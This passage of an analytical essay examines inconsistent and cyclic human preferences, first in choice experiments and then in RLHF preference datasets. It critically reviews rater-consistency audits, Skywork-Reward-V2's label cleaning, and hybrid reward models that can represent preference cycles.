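Asking people to give something up for the chance to postpone a choice can show that they value waiting. In an experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarize, people could commit to a lottery, commit to an amount of cash, or keep both options open for a week. Committing to either option added a small bonus to its prize. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred that a person who gave up both bonuses had incomplete preferences, much as in the small-improvement argument. She may also have waited because she was undecided and expected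 to know better in a week.

Letting chance decide is harder to interpret. Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between two gambles, one with unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. Half of the participants used the device more than once. In a later experiment, half of the people who did this were never willing to pay a small amount to use the device, and about a third always were. They concluded that the first group fitted a model of indecisiveness, while the second seemed to like randomizing.

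### Does deferral make the other choices more consistent?

If forced choices create inconsistencies, people who can put off a choice should be more consistent in the choices they do make. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Participants chose from 26 menus, each with two to five headsets drawn from a set of five with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose every time. The other could click "I'm not choosing now" and choose later, which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 and £6 respectively. One participant in four received a headset.

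An inconsistency could be a cycle or a direct reversal, in which someone picks one headset over another in one menu and does the opposite in a different menu.

| Participants with no inconsistency | Forced to choose | Could defer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% | 69% | 0.075 |
| Second experiment | 60% | 74% | 0.170 |
| Both together | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |

These figures leave out 58 people who deferred even when offered only one headset, and a few whose choices looked random. With both groups included, the shares are 56% and 72%, according to the *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022).

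Part of the 14-percentage-point gap in consistency between the forced group and the group that could defer is automatic, because people who defer make fewer choices and have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus. Almost none of the simulated people in the forced group were consistent, compared with about 10% in the group that could defer. Subtracting these shares from those of the real participants leaves 57% and 61%, a gap of about four points.

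The difference was clearest among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. In the third of participants who scored highest on indecisiveness, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when they could defer. In the lowest-scoring third, the figures were 70% and 72%. We would expect this pattern if forced choices turn indecision into inconsistency. But people filled in the questionnaire after making their choices, so a hard session could have affected their answers. The percentages are also not corrected for the fact that people who could defer made fewer choices.

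Some participants were probably undecided at first and worked out what they wanted as they chose. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded everyone's first five choices, the gap between the groups fell from 14 points to eight. A few practice comparisons might therefore remove some of the inconsistency without a deferral button.

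The evidence is weakest for pairwise comparisons. The headset data contained few cycles among the two-headset menus, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment in Alicante with all 15 pairs of six lotteries. Participants who deferred were more consistent than both those who could have deferred but did not and those who had to choose. Overall, however, being allowed to defer made no significant difference to consistency. A deferral button is still useful because it shows which comparisons a rater would rather not make, even if her other answers are no more consistent.

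### Keeping only the comparisons that fit

An analyst with old data cannot add a button, but can avoid forcing a complete ranking on a rater's answers. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule that keeps some comparisons and leaves gaps where the rest conflict. Write $x \succsim y$ if the rater judged $x$ at least as good as $y$. The transitive core keeps this judgment if two conditions hold for every option $z$:

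$$z \succsim x \;\Rightarrow\; z \succsim y \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \succsim z \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim z$$

The rule keeps the judgment that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ only if anything at least as good as $x$ is also at least as good as $y$, and $x$ is at least as good as anything that $y$ is at least as good as. Nishimura proves that the remaining comparisons are always transitive, and that this is the only rule that satisfies six requirements. Two of these are that the rule must never infer a preference that the rater's choices did not reveal, and that it must keep every comparison that is not part of any cycle.

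If there are no ties, the core keeps the comparisons that belong to no circular triad. In the earlier example of five chatbot answers, the circular triads were (B, C, E) and (B, D, E). The core therefore keeps five of the ten comparisons, which place A above all the others and C above D. It does not rank B and E against each other or against C and D, whereas Slater's method ranks all five answers.

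With an isolated cycle among three answers, the core drops all three comparisons.

This caution discards valid comparisons when the cycle comes from a slip. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, D, E, and her only mistake is to prefer E to A. That comparison forms a circular triad with each of the other three answers. The core therefore drops every comparison that involves A or E and keeps only the order B, C, D. Slater's method would recover the full ranking.

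The core can also turn ties into preferences the rater does not have. If a rater prefers A+ to A and calls both equal to B, the core ranks A+ above B and B above A. This is correct if she called them equal because the differences were too small to notice, as in the example with scores of 10, 10.6 and 11.2. But if she clicked "tie" because B was incomparable with the other two, she holds neither preference. Nishimura assumes that the rater has a complete and transitive order and that her cycles come from mistakes, so gaps in the core represent preferences the analyst could not recover. The method also requires an answer for every pair. Nishimura notes that no rule meets all six requirements once the data can contain gaps, so the core offers no reliable way to handle "cannot compare" answers.

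### Signs of ambivalence

If a rater repeats a cycle when shown the pairs in a new order, a slip is an unlikely explanation, and statistical tests for stable cycles measure how unlikely. These tests work well for a rater who chooses by counting the criteria each option wins on, but they miss a rater who finds the options incomparable and picks arbitrarily, because her answers change from one occasion to the next. Unlike a rater with no view, whose answers also change, she can say what each option has in its favour, and a noticeable improvement to one option does not settle her choice.

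An annotator's reasons are most informative if she gives them when she makes each choice, because she may look for a justification once she has seen the conflict. Reasons such as "A is more accurate", "B is clearer" and "C is shorter" suggest that three real considerations produced the cycle, although they do not show whether she would stand by it. "I thought C was the one with the sources" points to a mistake, and the analyst can check the text to see whether C has sources.

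A single refusal to revise is limited evidence of ambivalence, since refusal rates vary widely with the design of the experiment. It is stronger evidence if the rater can first explain in her own words why her choices leave no best answer. If she repeats the cycle, gave a relevant reason for each choice before she knew of the conflict, and keeps her answers once she understands the conflict, error is no longer the most likely explanation.

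## Contradictions and cycles in RLHF preference data

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences rarely collect the data needed to look for contradictions and cycles. In the simplest design, a rater reads a prompt, compares two answers and moves on to another prompt. She can do this thousands of times without comparing three answers to the same prompt with one another, so her judgments cannot form a cycle, however inconsistent her preferences are.

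Other developers ask raters to rank or score several answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, which cannot form a cycle because the form accepts only an order. Scores also rule out cycles, because numbers are ordered. A rater who would have made a cycle in separate comparisons has to resolve the conflict before she submits the form, and the data doesn't record that she did. The absence of cycles in such a data set is therefore no evidence that the raters' preferences are transitive.

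### What an audit needs

An analyst needs rater identifiers and complete triads to count the cycles that individual raters make, and repeated comparisons to separate stable cycles from random error.

Such an audit need not be large if raters answer whole triads twice. Suppose that 3% of raters have a stable cycle in a given triad, about what Birnbaum estimated for gambles, that the rest have a fixed order, and that everyone errs in one comparison in ten. On a single pass, 10.9% of triads would appear cyclic, compared with 9% from errors alone. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the analyst would need roughly 3,000 triads, plus 3,000 repeated comparisons to estimate the error rate, or about 12,000 judgments in total.

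If every rater answers her triad twice, the same cycle will appear both times in 2.2% of triads, compared with 0.7% from errors alone. About 400 triads, or 2,400 judgments, then give the same chance of detection. At 50 cents per judgment, a price from a costing example by Ghafouri and colleagues, this audit would cost $1,200. The calculation assumes one error rate for all pairs, but near-ties produce more repeated cycles, so the analyst should estimate error rates for near-ties separately.

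Ghafouri and colleagues propose a simpler check, in which each rater sees 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. This would reveal contradictions but no cycles, because repeating a pair doesn't supply the third pair of a triad. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but gives only a rough measure of anyone else. In 20 repeats, a rater who errs 10% of the time could easily reverse anywhere from one to seven answers.

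Their own study audits contradictions but does not count cycles, so it does not show how often individual raters of chatbot answers give cyclic judgments.

### Contradictory scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues needed data in which one person had judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a program to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, then compared the scores each person had given to similar prompts. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if it differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of such differences.

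| Data set | Similar pairs | Differing by 15 points or more | Median rater's own share | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% | 16.3 |

The 20% and 36% figures are not contradiction rates. For PRISM, the program matched prompts, and a person can reasonably score two replies to the same prompt differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies.

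The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 58 points on average for the overall average to be 23.7. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs, of which 55% differ by 15 points or more. That share fits the average and the median rater much better. But many of those pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt, so 55% is not a rate of contradiction either.

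The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these to be equivalent in meaning. In the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. Someone who gives the more graphic prompt 20 extra points is being perfectly consistent, but she still adds to the count of 240. Their more detailed results make it possible to break that number down:

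| Scores that differ by 15 points or more | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts, more than 15 points apart | 82 |
| Less harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher | 31 |
| More harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher, as expected | 106 |
| Remainder, presumably exactly 15 points apart | 21 |

Only 113 of the 673 pairs (17%) are therefore clear contradictions. Even this count depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts are equivalent and which are worse.

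The three equivalent pairs show two different kinds of inconsistency:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, more than a fifth of the raters scored the two versions over 30 points apart, but the averages are almost equal because some raters scored the first version much higher and others the second, and these differences cancel out. For the reactor, the first version scored 15 points higher on average, and one rater gave it 100 and the second version 0. The first version mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. Either the wording swayed the raters or they saw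 a real difference that the researcher had not, so adding more raters would not remove this difference.

A contradictory score is also weaker evidence of an unstable preference than a reversed choice. Suppose a rater gives two answers 80 and 60 points one day, and 60 and 40 the next. Both scores drop by 20 points, but she still prefers the first answer. If a developer trains only on which answer scored higher, the drop doesn't affect training.

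### Sorting the exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. This left 44 pairs, with differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They attributed these contradictions mostly to non-attitudes and to preferences constructed on the spot.

They coded each case for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of the scores, whether several criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. The type of content predicted the classification closely:

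| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement problem | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective questions | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical and political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first row includes the person who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Her three scores make three pairs, so she may account for three of the 18 cases. In the second row, someone gave the same accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache 89 points and 15 points. Among the tasks, a person asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook, which she scored 100 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem helpful or seem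 to fail to address the request.

The pattern in the table is strong partly because the sorting relied on the content. The researchers acknowledge that others might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

Some of the 44 pairs may not be contradictions, because the filter compared the prompt, the reply and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation. One person thanked the chatbot for its advice and scored its "You're welcome" reply 100 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so she may have been scoring the advice that came before. This explanation is less likely for "Hello", which normally opens a conversation.

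The 25 non-attitude cases are 57% of the exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, not of all PRISM ratings. The study does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among people who gave the same reply similar scores twice. Consistent scores can also be non-attitudes, for example when someone scores every greeting 50 out of habit.

Repeating questions also doesn't reveal differences in how raters interpret them. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each rater can give the same answer each time a question is repeated, yet their pooled judgments can still form a cycle. Instead of repeating questions, a developer could ask about each quality separately.

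### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Analysts may want to drop inconsistent raters or give their judgments less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues tested dropping them from the harm ratings in PluriHarms and report that this changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

They did not identify these raters by their contradictory answers. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

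$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within the theme vary as much as her scores in general, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives five prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 points in order of severity may have a ratio close to 1, while one who gives all five 100 points has a ratio of 0. A rater who distinguishes carefully between prompts can therefore appear to have weaker preferences than one who scores them all the same.

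Raters with below-median ratios gave prompts harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other raters did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Raters who count as inconsistent are thus more permissive on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and that treating all raters alike gives too much weight to unstable, permissive judgments. But the measure itself could produce some of this correlation, because a strict rater who scores almost everything in a harmful theme near 100 has little room to vary.

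To see how the labels would change, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only those with below-median ratios flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and using only those with above-median ratios flipped 11. Some labels would probably change with any half of the raters, because raters are closely divided on some prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 flips were due to the filter.

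A developer who adopted this filter would get stricter harm labels and probably a more cautious chatbot. The raters' consistency doesn't determine whether that would be an improvement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. They found that age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the inconsistency among the 97 raters in that analysis. The filter might therefore distort the demographic mix less than some exclusions in health surveys do, even though it changes the mix of opinions.

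### Correction by reward models and language models

Developers with millions of comparisons seldom go back to the original raters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe cleaning a preference dataset of 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources, of which they kept 26 million for training. They write that labels are "corrected or down-weighted" when they form cycles that contradict a reward model trained on human-verified data.

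People do part of the work at the start, but models make nearly all the corrections:

1. People check a small share of the pairs under a strict protocol. They may use search engines and language models but have to make the final judgment themselves.
2. Language models label more pairs, using similar pairs that people have labelled as examples. The first two steps cover fewer than a million pairs.
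3. The researchers train one reward model on the human-verified pairs, which they call the gold model, and another mostly on the labels from language models.
4. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, they keep an existing label if the gold model agrees with it and so does either the other reward model or a group of language models.
5. In an experimental version, they reverse the labels of some discarded pairs and add them back to the training data.

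These steps keep, relabel, reverse or discard a pair, so "down-weighted" seems to mean left out.

The procedure breaks cycles even though it checks each pair separately, because a reward model that gives each answer one score can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. Keeping only the choices that agree with the model therefore removes at least one from every cycle, whether the cycle came from a mistake, from pooling several people's preferences, or from one person's conflicting reasons.

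Most of the overruled labels were not human judgments. In the first two steps, Liu and colleagues used all the pairs that people had originally labelled, and they left the rest for automatic checking. In the large second stage, models are therefore mostly correcting labels from other models. Human labels are at greater risk in the first stage, where a new annotator or a language model can replace the original rater's choice without access to her reasons.

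At that stage, the researchers also prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded any pair for which an annotator could not decide which answer was better. Annotators followed guidelines that language models had written for each comparison, instead of simply saying which answer they preferred. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this promotes consistency but may fail to capture minority preferences.

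As evidence that the procedure resolves conflicts, they report how often different methods agreed with human judgment:

| Method | Objective comparisons | Subjective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| People and language models combined | 93% | 84% |

Liu and colleagues report 86% agreement on the pairs the automatic stage kept and 92% on those it reversed. Where they discuss these figures, they don't say whose judgments served as the standard or whether those people had followed the same guidelines. If they had, high agreement would show that the models apply the guidelines well, but not that the original raters would accept the corrections. Liu and colleagues also say they did not rigorously verify the reversed labels. They don't count cycles before and after the procedure, although they write that cycles cluster in the more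 subjective quarter of the data.

There is better evidence that the procedure improves reward models. In a test with an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs brought no improvement over the initial model, while adding cleaned pairs brought steady gains. Adding reversed pairs also raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so the reversed labels were probably right more often than wrong by the standards of those benchmarks. But such benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks a designated better answer, so a model would lose few points if it had learned nothing about comparisons on which a thoughtful rater is torn.

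In the smaller experiments, the benefit of human checking depended on what information the annotators had. The researchers started from a reward model with an average score of 71.0 and added data that people had checked under one of three conditions. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also saw the guidelines and a description of the task, it rose by 1.1, and when they could also use search engines and other tools, it rose by 3.2. In a separate comparison, relabelling by language models without human examples added 0.1. Having a person recheck a preference label therefore seems most useful when the annotator gets new information, at least for questions that she can settle by checking facts or running code.

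### Models that keep cycles

Instead of removing a cycle from the data, a developer can train a model that is able to represent it. The hybrid model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives each answer $i$ an ordinary score $r_i$, as Bradley-Terry does, along with a vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1. It predicts a preference for $i$ over $j$ from the sum of two parts:

$$s_{ij}=\underbrace{(r_i-r_j)}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v}_j}_{\text{cyclic}},\qquad P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

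The form of the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ makes the cyclic part change sign when the two answers swap places. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the cyclic part is the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. If A, B and C are at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, the angle from each answer to the next is 120 degrees. With equal ordinary scores, A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 0.87. The model also adjusts the strength of the cyclic part for each prompt. At a strength of 0.8, each answer beats the next with probability 2/3, which is the balanced cycle that no Bradley-Terry scores can fit.

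The ordinary scores can override the cycle. If A's ordinary score is 1 point higher than B's and C's and the cyclic part has full strength, A beats B by 1.87 and C by 0.13, so A is the best answer.

The ordinary scores also solve a problem with the earlier General Preference Model, which has only the cyclic part. If the model places answers on a circle, each one beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. Three answers that form a cycle never fit in one half-circle, so no fourth answer can beat all three, even though an excellent answer often should. Longer vectors let a fourth answer beat all three in some cases but not all. In the hybrid model, it only needs a high enough ordinary score.

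To test this, the researchers needed data with known cycles, so they built some from UltraFeedback, a data set with four answers per prompt and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked three answers so that A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third, and labelled the pairs accordingly. No rater had made these cyclic choices, and adding up the scores might have given a clear order among the same three answers. The scores probably came from a language model, since Liu and colleagues cite the work of UltraFeedback's creators as an example of machine-labelled preferences.

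The hybrid model learned these artificial preferences almost perfectly. It first identified the answer that beat all the others and then learned the cycle. The purely cyclic model with two-number vectors could not learn the cycle. The experiment shows that the hybrid model can represent a cycle alongside a best answer, but it provides no evidence that raters have such preferences.

The researchers also trained each type of model on 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. These are the average scores, with the better of two versions for the cyclic and hybrid models:

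| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Cyclic part only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The improvements are small. Removing individual features from the Llama version of the hybrid changed its average by between −0.97 and +0.58 points, so a gain of 0.85 may not mean much. The researchers highlight the hybrid's better results on questions with several equally good answers. All the reported scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, which suggests it has 102 questions. The hybrid's lead over the best alternative would then be one question for each base model. Equally good answers are also a different problem from cycles.

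Even a large improvement on such a benchmark would not show that the training data contained cycles. A data set with only one pair of answers per prompt has no triads from which a model could learn a cycle, and the cyclic part may help simply by making the model more flexible. The size of the cyclic part is also an unreliable measure of cyclic preferences. This part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). With that average, the cyclic part alone can shift an answer's typical result against the others by up to about half the cyclic part's maximum value, so it also does some of the ranking that the ordinary scores should do.

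The hybrid preference model had a mixed effect on finished chatbots. The researchers trained a chatbot with the same algorithm but different preference models, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with those of a reference model. After three rounds with the Gemma preference models, the chatbot won 43.0% of comparisons when trained with the hybrid and 40.1% when trained with Bradley-Terry, corrected for answer length. With the Llama preference models, it won 40.6% in both cases. A new training schedule that initially emphasizes the ordinary scores raised the hybrid's results to 44.8% with Gemma and 41.9% with Llama.

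A developer can audit an AI judge, a language model that compares answers in place of a person, far more easily than a human rater, because a program can have the judge compare every pair in a triad many times and in both orders. If the judge makes many cycles, no single score per answer will reproduce its labels. Such cycles would be evidence about the judge, which may, for example, favour whichever answer it reads first, but would not show how often people make cycles. Liu and colleagues noticed strong biases in the labels of different language models, so they put the two answers in random order and combine repeated judgments from several models. This should remove many random errors, but a majority of models can still form a pooled cycle, as a majority of people can.
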